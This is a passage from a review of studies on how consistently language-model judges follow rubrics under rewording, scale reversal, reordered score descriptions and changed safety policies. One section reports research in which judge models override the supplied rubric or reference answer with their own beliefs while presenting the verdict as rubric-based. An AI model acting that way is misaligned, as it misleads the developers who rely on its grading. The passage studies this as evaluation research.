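Gemma 4 31B was also one of the five steadiest judges when Bellibatlu and colleagues reworded short instructions. Their coherence prompts always made 5 the best score, so a judge that habitually gives good answers high numbers would have looked steady on them. Steadiness under paraphrase evidently doesn't carry over to a reversed scale.

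### Newer judges, reasoning judges and larger judges

The clearest improvement across generations is between two small OpenAI models. GPT-4o-mini lost 0.249 on SummEval, while the newer GPT-5-mini lost 0.042. GPT-5-mini also did much better on BiGGen-Bench, MT-Bench and JudgeBench, but somewhat worse on RewardBench.

Most of these comparisons probably use few items. Kim and colleagues ran the four open-weight judges on the full benchmarks, but they don't report how many items they used for the main results with the three OpenAI API models. For those models, they give a count only for a supplementary check, in which GPT-4o-mini produced 1,413 usable scores for summaries of 30 SummEval articles.

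The agreement rates suggest much smaller samples on the other benchmarks. On JudgeBench and RewardBench, every rate for GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.4 is a multiple of 1/60 after rounding, which would fit 60 answers per model on each benchmark, compared with 1,240 and 1,600 for the open-weight judges. By the same arithmetic, the API models judged about 120 answers on BiGGen-Bench and 180 on MT-Bench. If so, GPT-5-mini's RewardBench deficit of 0.117 is seven answers, and GPT-5.4's deficit of 0.017 is one.

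On BiGGen-Bench, GPT-5-mini has a smaller deficit than gpt-oss-120B (0.008 versus 0.044), but its confidence interval extends higher (to 0.100 versus 0.061), so it is unclear whether GPT-5-mini is steadier there. SummEval is the safest dataset for comparing the API models. The lower end of GPT-4o-mini's interval there is 0.211, far above the other two models' deficits.

The improvement could come from reasoning training, since GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.4 are reasoning models and GPT-4o-mini isn't. It could equally come from anything else OpenAI changed between the two generations, and the study didn't test the same model with thinking on and off. Its prompts told every judge to write an analysis before scoring, so GPT-4o-mini and Gemma had the chance to reason about what each number meant, but they still had the largest deficits on most benchmarks.

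Newer models don't necessarily have smaller deficits either. Gemma 4 31B is much newer than GPT-4o-mini, but its five deficits average 0.197, almost the same as GPT-4o-mini's 0.198.

Qwen3.5 122B had a larger deficit than Qwen3.5 27B on four benchmarks, but only by 0.011 to 0.030, and its deficit on JudgeBench was smaller by 0.033. These gaps are small, and the 122B model is larger only by total parameter count. The results are therefore weak evidence that size makes a judge worse, though they are better evidence that adding parameters doesn't fix the problem. GPT-5.4 also did no better than the smaller GPT-5-mini on SummEval.

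### Rubric order and score labels

Earlier evidence favoured larger judges. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Dou and colleagues, 2025) tested changes to how the scale looked that didn't change which end was best. The score descriptions were listed from 5 down to 1 or shuffled, or the numbers were replaced with letter grades (E to A) or Roman numerals. The flip rate is the share of scores that differed from those under the ordinary rubric. Averaging the paper's four benchmarks gives these flip rates.

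| Judge | Listed from 5 to 1 | Shuffled | Letter grades | Roman numerals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 23% | 24% | 19% | 18% |
| DeepSeek-V3 671B | 25% | 34% | 21% | 21% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 29% | 28% | 25% | 21% |
| Qwen3 32B | 29% | 29% | 27% | 35% |
| Qwen3 8B | 41% | 35% | 31% | 35% |

Li and colleagues conclude that more capable and larger judges tend to be more robust. GPT-4o was the steadiest in every column, and Qwen3 8B was the least steady in most of them. But DeepSeek-V3, which has nearly thirty times as many parameters as Mistral Small, was less steady than it when the descriptions were out of order and no steadier with Roman numerals. With Roman numerals, Qwen3 32B also lost its advantage over Qwen3 8B, mainly because 52% of its scores changed on one benchmark, MT-Bench.

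These are raw flip rates, without a rerun of the unchanged prompt to show how many scores would have changed anyway. When Bellibatlu and colleagues repeated an identical coherence prompt, Qwen3 8B changed 27% of its scores and Qwen3 32B changed 2%. If the noise was similar here, it could explain most of the 8B model's flips and almost none of the 32B model's, which would make the larger model the more sensitive of the two. Because the tasks and prompts differ, this is a reason to doubt the ranking but doesn't establish the reverse.

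The layout tests are also easier than reversal for a judge that relies on the usual meanings of the labels. The number 5, or the letter A, still marks the best answer, so the judge can pass without using the descriptions.

Li and colleagues also tried adding an example answer with a score attached. When the example was scored between 1 and 4, DeepSeek-V3 and both Qwen3 judges tended to give other answers a similar score, which looks like a bias towards whichever number is prominent in the prompt. Adding an example marked 5 changed 35% to 49% of scores, depending on the judge and benchmark. On BiGGen-Bench, GPT-4o's scores changed the most (46%) and Mistral Small's the least (35%). Many of those changes may be improvements, because an example adds information about what the rubric's author wants, and agreement with the reference scores was generally best with an example marked 5.

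A later study, *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues, 2026), gives a cleaner comparison of sizes. It tested a smaller and a larger judge from each of three families. Each judge saw every item under ten orderings of the five score descriptions, with each score appearing twice in each position. A judge with no preference for a position should therefore choose each one 20% of the time. The table gives the strength of the preference as Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (no preference) to 1.

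| Family | Smaller judge | Larger judge |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss | 20B: 0.080 | 120B: 0.019 |
| Qwen3.5 | 9B: 0.040 | 27B: 0.042 |
| Gemma 3 | 12B: 0.069 | 27B: 0.114 |

The larger judge was better in one family, the same in another and worse in the third. On SummEval, Gemma 3 27B chose the description in last position 31% of the time and the one in first position 12%. The smaller gpt-oss model leaned towards the first.

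More reasoning effort didn't reliably help. Xu and colleagues ran both gpt-oss models at low, medium and high effort. On a set of human-written stories, the 20B model's test statistic for position bias fell from 151 at low effort to 43 at medium, then rose to 58 at high. This fits the idea that some reasoning helps but more may not.

Even gpt-oss-120B, the judge with the weakest preference, often changed its choice of best answer. Xu and colleagues ranked four answers to each prompt twice, first by their average score over ten orderings and then by their average over ten runs of the usual order. The two rankings had different top answers on 21% to 38% of prompts for gpt-oss-120B, and on 15% to 41% across all the judges. Some of these changes may only break ties, because ten runs of one order at temperature zero give nearly the same whole number each time, while averaging over orderings produces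 fractions. A developer who trains on the top answer would still get a different label.

Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, also found that upgrading the judge had limited benefits. Among Qwen3 judges from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, only the step from 1.7 to 4 billion gave a robust gain, and stronger judges had smaller position and length biases but still showed both.

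### Which criteria are most affected

The scale's direction mattered most when the judge had to form an overall impression. On SummEval, six of the seven judges in the reversal study had their largest deficit on coherence or relevance and their smallest on consistency, which a judge can check against the source article. On BiGGen-Bench, questions about other people's beliefs and intentions were among the three most affected kinds for six judges, while questions about sticking to a supplied text were the least affected.

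Kim and colleagues hypothesize that a judge is steadier when it can check a criterion against something outside its own impression, but some of their own results fit this poorly. Safety was the second most affected capability on BiGGen-Bench despite having fairly explicit criteria, and GPT-5.4's largest deficit on SummEval was on consistency. The coherence result does match the rewording tests by Bellibatlu and colleagues, where coherence was also the least stable task.

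### Averaging over both directions

Kim and colleagues propose scoring each answer once on each scale, converting the reversed score and taking the mean. Write $q$ for the score a judge would give if the numbers had no influence on it, and $b_n$ and $b_r$ for its errors on the standard and reversed scales after conversion. The average is

$$\frac{(q + b_n) + (q + b_r)}{2} = q + \frac{b_n + b_r}{2}$$

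so the errors cancel completely only if they are equal and opposite. Take an answer that deserves a 3 and a judge that drifts one number too high on either scale. It prints 4 both times, which converts to 4 and 2, and the average is the correct 3. If the judge drifts only on the standard scale, the converted scores are 4 and 3, and the average of 3.5 removes half of the error.

Averaging can't correct a judge that ignores the definitions altogether. If it gives an answer 5 on both scales, the average is 3 once the reversed scale's score is converted back, and the same happens if it gives 2 on both. Every answer ends up with the same score, so the judge's verdicts are lost.

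Averaging gave small gains over a single standard pass. Agreement with human ratings rose in 13 of 14 combinations of judge and benchmark, though typically by only a point or two. For Gemma on SummEval, the rank correlation with human scores rose from 0.394 to 0.408. On the benchmarks with a known better answer, accuracy rose in 17 of 21 combinations, and nine of those gains were clearly above zero. Averaging helped partly because whole-number scores often tie, and half points break those ties.

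Mixing directions takes two passes, so the fairer comparison is with two passes in the same direction. Kim and colleagues made this comparison for the four open-weight judges. Mixing did not clearly beat both two standard passes and two reversed passes in any of the 20 combinations. On RewardBench, mixing beat two standard passes by 2.8 percentage points for Gemma but beat two reversed passes by only 0.2, so the apparent gain came mostly from Gemma grading that benchmark better on the reversed scale. On SummEval, Gemma did slightly worse with mixing than with two standard passes.

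Averaging guarantees that, apart from noise, the final score doesn't depend on which direction of the scale the developer treats as standard. This is useful for a judge such as GPT-4o-mini, whose ranking of the four models on BiGGen-Bench changed considerably when the scale was flipped. But averaging leaves the judge as sensitive as before to the rest of the rubric's wording.

The same approach works for rubric order, with the same limits. Xu and colleagues found that averaging over orderings improved agreement with people mainly for judges with a strong position bias. For the judges that benefited, three orderings gave about two-thirds of the gain from ten, and random orderings worked as well as balanced ones. Telling judges to ignore the order of the options had almost no effect, but giving them a worked reference point at each end of the scale reduced the bias by about a third.

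## Do stronger judges follow a change in the rubric's meaning more closely?

Reversing a scale relabels the scores but doesn't change the criteria. To test whether a judge follows its criteria, researchers have to change them and check that the right verdicts change too. Few have done this with judges of different strengths. In the results so far, a very small judge did badly and today's cheap commercial judges did much better, but the strongest judges' verdicts shifted no more than those of the cheap ones.

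### Five rewrites and a switch of policy

The main evidence comes from Weng and colleagues. They had GPT-5.4, which wasn't one of the judges they tested, rewrite one safety policy for AI agents in five ways.

| Rewrite | What it does | Meant to keep the meaning? |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax | Turns active sentences into passive ones and reorders clauses | Yes |
| Synonyms | Replaces "must not" with "is prohibited from" | Yes |
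| Exceptions | Moves an exception from inside a rule to the front | Yes |
| Weaker verb | Replaces "must not" with "should avoid" | No |
| Framing | Describes safe behaviour first instead of unsafe behaviour | No |

Three annotators checked the equivalent rewrites on the six points described earlier. When a rewrite failed, the researchers generated new ones until all three annotators passed one. They say every equivalent rewrite in the main analysis passed this check, but they describe annotating only 500 pairs. GPT-5.4-mini alone judged 500 logs under three equivalent rewrites each, so the claim can be true only if many logs shared a rewrite.

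They also wrote a strict and a lenient version of the whole policy. The strict one uses "must not", "any" and "no exceptions", and tells the judge to answer UNSAFE when in doubt. The lenient one uses "should avoid" and "where reasonable", and tells the judge to lean towards SAFE in borderline cases. Under the strict version, sharing user data is unsafe unless the user explicitly authorized that exact recipient. Under the lenient version, it is unsafe if there is clear evidence that the user didn't authorize the recipient, or if the disclosure causes significant harm.

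The logs came from two public benchmarks, ASSEBench and R-Judge. ASSEBench has two human labels for each log, one under strict labelling rules and one under lenient ones. Weng and colleagues call a log clear if the two labels match and ambiguous if they differ.

### How far each judge moved

Each judge read 200 ASSEBench logs under both the strict and the lenient policy.

| Judge | Verdicts that changed | UNSAFE to SAFE | SAFE to UNSAFE |
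|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 70.5% | 141 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 61.5% | 122 | 1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.0% | 118 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 35.0% | 70 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 32.0% | 64 | 0 |

Of the 516 verdicts that changed, 515 moved in the intended direction, so even the cheap judges evidently responded to the policy. The frontier judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, ranked third of five, just behind the much smaller GPT-5.4-mini. This result bears most directly on whether stronger judges are more responsive, and it gives no sign that they are.

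The small gap between the two OpenAI models means little. When Weng and colleagues collected the data again, GPT-5.4-mini rose to 64.0%, Haiku fell to 24.0% and DeepSeek to 62.0%. Providers may have updated the models in between.

The larger gaps look more like consistent differences between judges. On a third benchmark, ATBench, DeepSeek changed 71% of its verdicts and GPT-5.4-mini 59%, while Haiku and Gemini changed 25% each. Under a second base policy, with its own strict and lenient versions, DeepSeek and GPT-5.4-mini again changed more verdicts (60% and 58%) than Gemini and Haiku (47% and 45%). All four are cheap models of a similar class, so something other than overall strength explains the differences.

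A judge can only move from UNSAFE to SAFE on logs it marked UNSAFE under the strict policy, so a low flip rate could have two causes. Haiku may have kept many UNSAFE verdicts under the lenient policy, or it may have given fewer under the strict one.

### Should those verdicts have changed?

A judge can change many verdicts in the intended direction without following the rubric closely. One that answered UNSAFE to everything under the strict policy and SAFE to everything under the lenient one would change every verdict in the intended direction, but it would be useless because it would ignore the content it was judging.

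ASSEBench's human labels roughly indicate how many verdicts should change. People gave each clear log the same label under strict and lenient rules, and each ambiguous log different labels. A judge that applied the same standards would therefore change its verdict only on the ambiguous logs. The published percentages imply 150 clear logs and 50 ambiguous ones for each of the small judges.

| Judge | Changed on 150 clear logs | Changed on 50 ambiguous logs |
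|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 102 (68%) | 39 (78%) |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 88 (59%) | 35 (70%) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 47 (31%) | 17 (34%) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 45 (30%) | 25 (50%) |
| Judge matching the human labels | 0 | 50 |

By this measure, all four judges changed their verdicts too often. DeepSeek changed its verdict on 102 clear logs. People gave each of those logs the same label under both sets of rules, so one of DeepSeek's two verdicts on each log contradicts that label. Gemini separated the two kinds of log best, although it ranked near the bottom on the overall flip rate.

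Weng and colleagues don't report how many of GPT-5.6 Sol's 118 verdict changes were on clear logs and how many were on ambiguous ones. If its sample had the same mix of the two, at least 68 of the changes were on clear logs, even if it changed its verdict on every ambiguous one. It would then have changed its verdict on at least 45% of the clear logs, a larger share than Haiku or Gemini and possibly a smaller one than GPT-5.4-mini.

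This measure is imperfect because ASSEBench's labellers didn't use either policy. A person told to answer UNSAFE when in doubt might also mark many of the clear logs UNSAFE. The researchers would need people to apply both policies to the same logs to know how many verdicts should have changed, and so whether GPT-5.6 Sol's 59% is too high or too low.

### Smaller changes in meaning

The next table gives the excess flip rate for each rewrite, in percentage points.

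| Judge | Syntax | Synonyms | Exceptions | Weaker verb | Framing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.3 | −0.6 | 2.7 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.5 | 1.1 | 6.4 | 4.9 | 6.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 9.1 | −2.5 | 3.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10.4 | 5.8 | 6.6 | 6.1 | 9.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.0 | −1.5 | −0.8 | 1.2 | 0.6 |

Weng and colleagues report that the largest effect of an equivalent rewrite was 9.1%, for DeepSeek when exceptions in its policy were moved. But they report a 10.4% effect for Gemini when the syntax changed. Gemini also returned unreadable verdicts on many rewritten policies. Its syntax effect was only 2.1% in the later collection, so its original results may be a poor guide to the current model.

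Moving an exception to the front changed 9.1% of DeepSeek's verdicts beyond noise, while weakening "must not" to "should avoid" changed none. A judge that followed meaning closely would react at least as much to the weakened rule as to the moved exception.

GPT-5.6 Sol barely reacted to any of the five rewrites. That is the right response to the first three. For the other two, Sol may have missed a real change, or the change may have been too small to matter. The annotators had judged that some of these rewrites preserved the whole meaning, and many logs contain violations that are just as bad under "should avoid" as under "must not".

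Replacing only the verb changed about 1% of Sol's verdicts beyond noise, while switching the whole policy changed 59%. The switch altered the verbs, the thresholds and the instruction for doubtful cases together. The thresholds and that instruction probably account for most of the effect, but the experiment didn't test them separately. The result shows that a strong judge responds to an obvious rewrite, but not whether it would respond to one altered threshold in a long policy.

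The small judges also reacted to text that had no bearing on the criteria. Adding version numbers and review notes to the policy changed between 2.5% (Gemini) and 10.5% (GPT-5.4-mini) of verdicts. These rates are not adjusted for noise, and GPT-5.4-mini disagrees with itself 6.8% of the time. But noise should change verdicts in both directions about equally, and GPT-5.4-mini changed 16 verdicts from SAFE to UNSAFE and only 5 the other way. All seven of Haiku's changes were to UNSAFE. The judges may have taken the official-looking notes as a sign of a stricter policy.

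The evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol is stable under equivalent rewrites also comes from a single base policy. GPT-5.4-mini had the smallest excess flip rate of the four small judges under that policy (1.1%) and the largest under the second one (6.1%). Only the small judges were tested on the second policy, so Sol could also be less stable under a different policy.

### Flips on clear cases

Weng and colleagues call a flip unreasonable if it happened on a clear log under an equivalent rewrite. Unreasonable flips made up 18% of all flips for GPT-5.4-mini, 29% for Gemini, 31% for Haiku, 43% for DeepSeek and 31% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The researchers present the GPT-5.6 Sol result as evidence that a frontier judge still fails.

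The 31% is the share of Sol's flips that were on clear logs, not the rate at which Sol flips on clear logs. Unlike the excess flip rate, it is not corrected for noise. A judge that never reacts to wording but sometimes contradicts itself will still have some of its flips on clear logs by chance.

The sample determines how many. The judges that read 200 logs had 100 clear and 50 ambiguous ones from ASSEBench, and each log had five rewrites, three of them equivalent. If a judge's flips were pure noise, spread evenly, the unreasonable share would be

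$$\frac{100 \times 3}{150 \times 5} = 40\%$$

Sol's 31% is below that. GPT-5.4-mini's 18% isn't directly comparable with the others because its sample had equal numbers of clear and ambiguous logs. Pure noise would give 30% in that sample.

Haiku and Sol both had 31% of their flips on clear logs, but for different reasons. Adding the noise back to Haiku's excess flip rates gives an estimated 39 flips on the ASSEBench logs, about 12 of them in the 300 comparisons on clear logs. That is 4%, against a noise rate of 0.7%, so rewording caused most of them. The same estimate for Sol is about 14 flips in 300, or 5%, which is below its noise rate of 6.3%, so its flips on clear logs seem to be ordinary noise.

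DeepSeek's case is a real failure of invariance. In one log, an agent republishes copyrighted material from a public-health website, and people labelled it SAFE under both sets of rules. DeepSeek marked it SAFE three times under the original policy and again under the syntax rewrite. When the rewrite used synonyms or moved the exception, DeepSeek marked the same log UNSAFE and explained that the agent had republished copyrighted content without checking authorization.

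An unreasonable flip can also correct a mistake, though it is still a sign of instability. In another example, an agent correctly refuses an illegal request. The judge marks the refusal UNSAFE four times under the original policy, then correctly marks it SAFE after the exception is moved.

### The Policy Invariance Score

Weng and colleagues combine their measurements into a Policy Invariance Score, which runs from 0 to 1:

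$$\text{PIS} = \max\big(0,\; 1 - S\,(0.4\,E + 0.3\,(1 - D) + 0.3\,U)\big)$$

$E$ is the excess flip rate under equivalent rewrites (counted as zero if negative), $D$ is the share of strict-to-lenient flips in the intended direction, $U$ is the unreasonable share, and $S$ is a scaling constant set to 5. Scores of 0.8 and above count as "Robust", and scores below 0.4 as "Unreliable".

For GPT-5.6 Sol, $E$ is zero and $D$ is 1, so the score is $1 - 5 \times 0.3 \times 0.31 \approx 0.54$, or "Fragile". The whole deduction comes from the unreasonable share, $U$. $U$ also accounts for 87% to 90% of the deduction for GPT-5.4-mini, Haiku and DeepSeek, even though $E$ has the largest weight, because $E$ is a few percent for these judges and $U$ is tens of percent.

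The next table shows the scores recalculated in two ways. One sets $S$ to 1. The other keeps $S$ at 5 but drops the unreasonable share and scales the other two weights up to add to 1.

| Judge | Published score | With $S = 1$ | Without the unreasonable share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.70 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.54 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.47 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.28 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
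| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.03 to 0.41 | 0.81 to 0.88 | 0.24 to 0.78 |

(Gemini has a range because its unreadable verdicts can count either as flips or as missing data.)

The scaling constant $S$ doesn't change the order of the judges, but it affects how robust they appear. The researchers chose $S = 5$ because it puts the worst judge's score near zero, then reported that the judges' scores differ by more than a factor of 20. With $S = 1$, every judge would count as "Robust" and the best would score less than 20% higher than the worst.

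Weng and colleagues drew 2,000 random sets of weights, and GPT-5.4-mini came first among the four small judges in nearly all of them. GPT-5.6 Sol wasn't in that check. With the other two weights kept in proportion, Sol overtakes GPT-5.4-mini only if the weight on the unreasonable share falls below about 7%. So Sol, the frontier judge, ranks below its small relative almost entirely because of the unreasonable share, which noise and the sample mix can produce without any wording effect.

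The score can also depend on a single flip when a judge is very steady. If a judge flipped only once in the whole test, and that flip was on a clear log under an equivalent rewrite, its unreasonable share would be 100% and it would score 0. If the flip was on an ambiguous log, the judge would score about 1.

DeepSeek's score is 0.28 in the original data, 0.48 in the later collection and 0.66 under the second policy, where it was the highest of the four. The score does not measure how much a judge responds, because $D$ records only the direction of the flips. A judge that changed one verdict out of 200 after the strict-to-lenient switch would get the maximum score for responsiveness. The separate measurements are far more useful than the total, and Weng and colleagues recommend publishing both.

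### A weak judge that misses reversals

A much smaller judge did worse on a simpler test. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) used Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, to grade medical answers as pass or fail on individual criteria from the HealthBench benchmark.

In one experiment, the researchers kept the criterion fixed and changed whether the answer met it. Another small model wrote one answer to satisfy the criterion and one to violate it, and the researchers inspected the pairs. The judge should pass the first answer and fail the second.

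| Outcome across 493 pairs | Share |
|---|---|
| Passed the satisfying answer and failed the violating one | 37.7% |
| Did the reverse | 17.8% |
| Passed both | 21.7% |
| Failed both | 22.7% |

The judge passed 59% of the satisfying answers and 40% of the violating ones. If its two verdicts on each pair were unrelated, those pass rates alone would produce the expected result in 36% of pairs, so 37.7% is hardly better. (Bagaria and colleagues put the share of unchanged verdicts at 39.6%, but their counts give 44.4%.)

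In the other experiment, the answer stayed fixed and the criterion was reversed, which changed the rubric's meaning. The verdict changed as intended in 16.8% of cases when the model Gemma wrote the answer and 32.2% when Llama did.

These numbers probably make the judge look worse than it is. In most of the remaining cases the judge failed the answer under both versions of the criterion (82.4% for Gemma and 64.7% for Llama), and that can be correct. For example, an answer that doesn't mention doctors fails both "recommends seeing a doctor" and "advises against seeing a doctor". The researchers checked by hand that the reversals kept the intended meaning, but an opposite isn't always a strict negation. The judge also ran at temperature 1, without reruns to measure noise.

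Bagaria and colleagues tested only one judge, a weak 7-billion-parameter model from 2024, so they had no basis for saying that their findings are "not a model capacity limitation". When the small commercial judges in the safety study changed their judgments, they almost always followed the change in policy. The tests differ too much for an exact comparison, but the 7-billion-parameter model was plausibly too weak to apply a criterion reliably.

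### More detailed instructions

*Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) found that extra instructions helped only the strongest judges. Eleven language models marked answers to 400 trivia questions against reference answers, using four prompts between 45 and 301 tokens long. The shorter prompts asked only for a verdict, and the longer ones added guidelines and then examples. The study measured agreement with human markers using Scott's pi, which corrects for chance much as kappa does.

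GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3 70B and Llama 3.1 70B agreed with people about equally well under every prompt and improved slightly when the prompts were more detailed. The weaker judges got worse as the instructions grew. The researchers suggest that these models couldn't follow many instructions at once.

The study can't establish that strong judges follow a rubric better, though its result is often read that way. The longer prompts described the same standard in more detail, and Thakur and colleagues suggest that the top judges already held something close to that standard. A judge that ignored the guidelines and marked by its own sense of a correct answer would have done just as well. They conclude that better models are more robust to the prompt but "difficult to 'steer'".

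Their error analysis hints that judges are lenient when the marking rule is stricter than their own standard. Human markers rejected incomplete answers, such as one that named the Tudor monarchs as "Edward, Mary, and Elizabeth" without their numbers. GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3 70B, the strongest judges of 2024, rejected only 34% and 23% of incomplete answers, respectively, although both rejected at least 96% of answers that named the wrong person.

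### Explicit checks leave little room for size to matter

In *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026) had three sizes of Claude model (Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5) grade 72 reports on the security of simulated cloud accounts, using rubrics with different content. The researchers had planted the security problems themselves, so they knew which reports were correct. A report passed only if the judge answered yes to every check in the rubric.

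A person wrote one set of six checks for each account, and Opus generated another set of twelve. The generated checks required things the task hadn't asked for, such as advice on how to fix each problem. All three judges passed 96% to 100% of the correct reports under the human-written checks and 0% to 4% under the generated ones. The smallest judge followed the change in content as closely as the largest.

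The judges diverged when the rubric was vague. One rubric was a general scale from 1 to 5 that did not specify what deserved a 5, the only passing score. Under it, Haiku passed 3 of 24 correct reports (12.5%) and Opus passed 19 of the same 24 (79.2%). Sonnet passed 56.2% of the correct reports.

Responsiveness depends heavily on how explicit the rubric is. When each check is a yes-or-no question about whether something is present, a small current model can answer it, so a larger one can't do better. A larger judge might follow a subtle threshold more closely, but these checks were too easy to show whether it does.

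### Judges that put their own standard first

A strong judge could also respond less than a weak one to a change in the rubric's meaning. Stronger models know more and have firmer views about what is correct or harmful, so they may apply those views when the rubric differs. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) describes how this could go unnoticed. Criteria such as "harmful" or "novel" have borderline cases where reasonable people disagree, and the model has to decide them anyway. It then decides by its own values, but the verdict looks as though it followed from the rubric.

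The best test is to give the judge a standard it has reason to reject. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) does this for factual questions by replacing the reference answer with one that conflicts with what the judge learned in training. For example, if the reference for "What is the capital of Australia?" is "Sydney", a judge told to mark against the reference should pass "Sydney" and fail "Canberra". The judges often marked by their own knowledge instead.

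The researchers argue that a judge should follow the reference whether or not it agrees, and they suggest training judges to do this on examples where they disagree with the reference. A developer might prefer a judge that overrides a reference containing an honest mistake, but such a judge would also fail to follow unusual rules that the developer intends.

A stronger judge could be either more or less likely to grade by a false reference. It follows instructions better, which makes it more likely to use the reference, but it also recognizes more false references, and a judge can override an error only if it notices it.

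*Cherry-pick Override* (2026) tests whether judges will rule that the evidence on a claim is conflicting when their instructions allow that verdict. On some claims where that verdict was correct, the judges sided with one party instead. On most of these claims, the judge had listed evidence against its own verdict before ruling.

Two open-weight judges had noticed the opposing evidence in fewer of their mistakes, 27 of 58 for one and 13 of 37 for the other. The remaining judges, including Claude Sonnet 5, had usually noticed the evidence they ruled against. Two judges also gave similar results when asked afresh whether the evidence was two-sided, so simple misreading is an unlikely explanation. These are shares of each judge's mistakes, so they don't show that stronger judges made more mistakes. They suggest that when a stronger judge errs, it is more likely to have disregarded the opposing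 evidence than to have missed it.

There is also evidence that judges don't override the rubric with their own standards. When Asgari and colleagues asked Claude models to review the handwritten checks, the models added requirements, such as advice on fixing problems, and the share of correct reports that passed fell from 97% to 6%. Yet Claude models, acting as judges, had passed nearly all of those reports under the original checks. The models would evidently set a stricter standard themselves, but they don't apply it when a checklist leaves it out.

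Answering each check separately may have helped the judges keep to the rubric. On a different set of answers, which people had already judged faithful to their sources, Sonnet passed 41% when it answered ten checks separately and a single failed check was enough to fail an answer. It passed 75% when it read the same ten criteria as one paragraph and gave an overall verdict, which let it weigh the criteria against each other. That is close to the 81% it passed by its own standard, with no rubric.

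The lenient safety policy also tests this, because it permits behaviour that the strict policy treats as a violation. Under the lenient policy, GPT-5.6 Sol changed 118 of 200 verdicts to SAFE, so on those logs it followed the written policy over any conflicting standard it had learned in training.

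## Why do studies disagree about size, generation and reasoning?

The main studies changed different things in the prompt, used different answer formats and compared different sets of judges.

| Study | What changed | Judges compared | Noise subtracted? | Answer format | Are stronger judges steadier? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bellibatlu and colleagues | Wording of short instructions | 25, mostly small and mid-sized | Yes | Two options, or 1–5 | Newer ones mostly, larger ones sometimes |
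| Subasic and colleagues | Paraphrased judge prompts | 5 of different sizes and ages | Compared with reruns on a sample | Yes/no, 1–5 or 1–10 | No clear pattern |
| Weng and colleagues | Rewritten safety policy | 4 cheap, 1 frontier | Yes | SAFE or UNSAFE | The frontier judge was steady under rewording but no more responsive |
| Kim and colleagues | Direction of the scale | 7 from three developers | Yes | 1–5 or 1–10 | Newer ones sometimes, larger ones no |
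| Li and colleagues | Order and labels of the scores | 5, from 8 to 671 billion parameters | No | Five levels | Mostly yes |
| Xu and colleagues | Order of the score descriptions | A smaller and a larger model from 3 families | Partly | 1–5 | Different in each family |
| Jayarao and colleagues | Irrelevant cues | 3 sizes of Qwen3, thinking on and off | No | Choice of two | Yes, with thinking on |
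| Wang and colleagues | False majority claims and citations | Reasoning models and their relatives | No | Choice between answers | Mixed |
| Zhou and colleagues | Twelve misleading cues | Old, small, large and reasoning models | No | Choice of two | Yes, though a strong non-reasoning model did as well |
| *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* | Prompt detail, scale and reasoning effort | 10 reasoning models | No | True/false, or ratings | Effort made no difference on average |

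The three groups that most clearly answered yes (Li, Jayarao, Zhou) did not subtract the judges' noise, and two of them tested resistance to irrelevant cues instead of changes to the rubric. The three groups that subtracted noise throughout (Bellibatlu, Weng, Kim) all reached more qualified answers.

Sampling noise alone can lower agreement as much as paraphrasing does. When Subasic et al. reran unchanged prompts at a temperature of 0.7 instead of close to zero, Fleiss' kappa was 0.39, about the same as the average after paraphrasing. A study that samples at around 0.7 without subtracting this noise, as Jayarao et al. and Wang et al. did, could therefore report a large effect even if its edits had none.

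### A wider scale leaves more room to flip

Coherence is the least stable task in the JudgeSense results and the only one that judges score from one to five. To see how much the scale contributes, Bellibatlu and colleagues relabelled every score of 4 or 5 as "high" and every score from 1 to 3 as "low", including the scores from repeated prompts. The average wording effect shrank from −0.181 to −0.074, and the average reduction per judge was 58.6%. Coherence was still the least stable task, but its effect fell from three times that of factuality to about 1.3 times.

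More categories produce more flips even when the judge reacts to a rewording in the same way. Suppose the quality of summaries is spread evenly from 0.5 to 5.5, the judge rounds to the nearest whole number, and a rewording raises every assessment by 0.2. A score changes only if the assessment was less than 0.2 below one of the four boundaries (1.5, 2.5, 3.5 and 4.5). Each of these four ranges contains 0.2/5 = 4% of the summaries, so 16% of scores change. With two labels there is only one boundary, so 4% of scores change.

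Collapsing the real scores removed less than the 75% in this example. One likely reason is that many scores lie close to the cut between 3 and 4, since people gave 35% of the summaries a 4. The researchers acknowledge that a different cut would remove a different share.

A scale with few options can also hide real differences between judges. If a rewording moves a judge from a confident yes to a hesitant yes, its verdict stays the same, but the same change might have lowered a numeric score from 5 to 4. On the preference task, 13 of the 20 usable results were too small for the test to detect reliably, as were 10 of 24 on factuality. A study that uses only two-option questions may conclude that judge strength makes no difference because its scale is too coarse to show one.

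Not every changed score on a wide scale is a serious failure. Gemma 4 31B gave the same coherence score under both wordings on 85% of summaries, but its weighted kappa, which penalizes small changes less than large ones, was 0.94. Judges can even be more accurate on finer scales. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, ten judges rated sentences for sentiment and toxicity. After conversion to a common 1–7 range, their average error was 0.44 points on scales of 0–1 and 0–100, compared with 0.55 on the two seven-point scales. A flip rate would probably have made the finer scales look worse, because a move from 71 to 72 counts as a flip.

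### Yes/no tasks look steadier than they are

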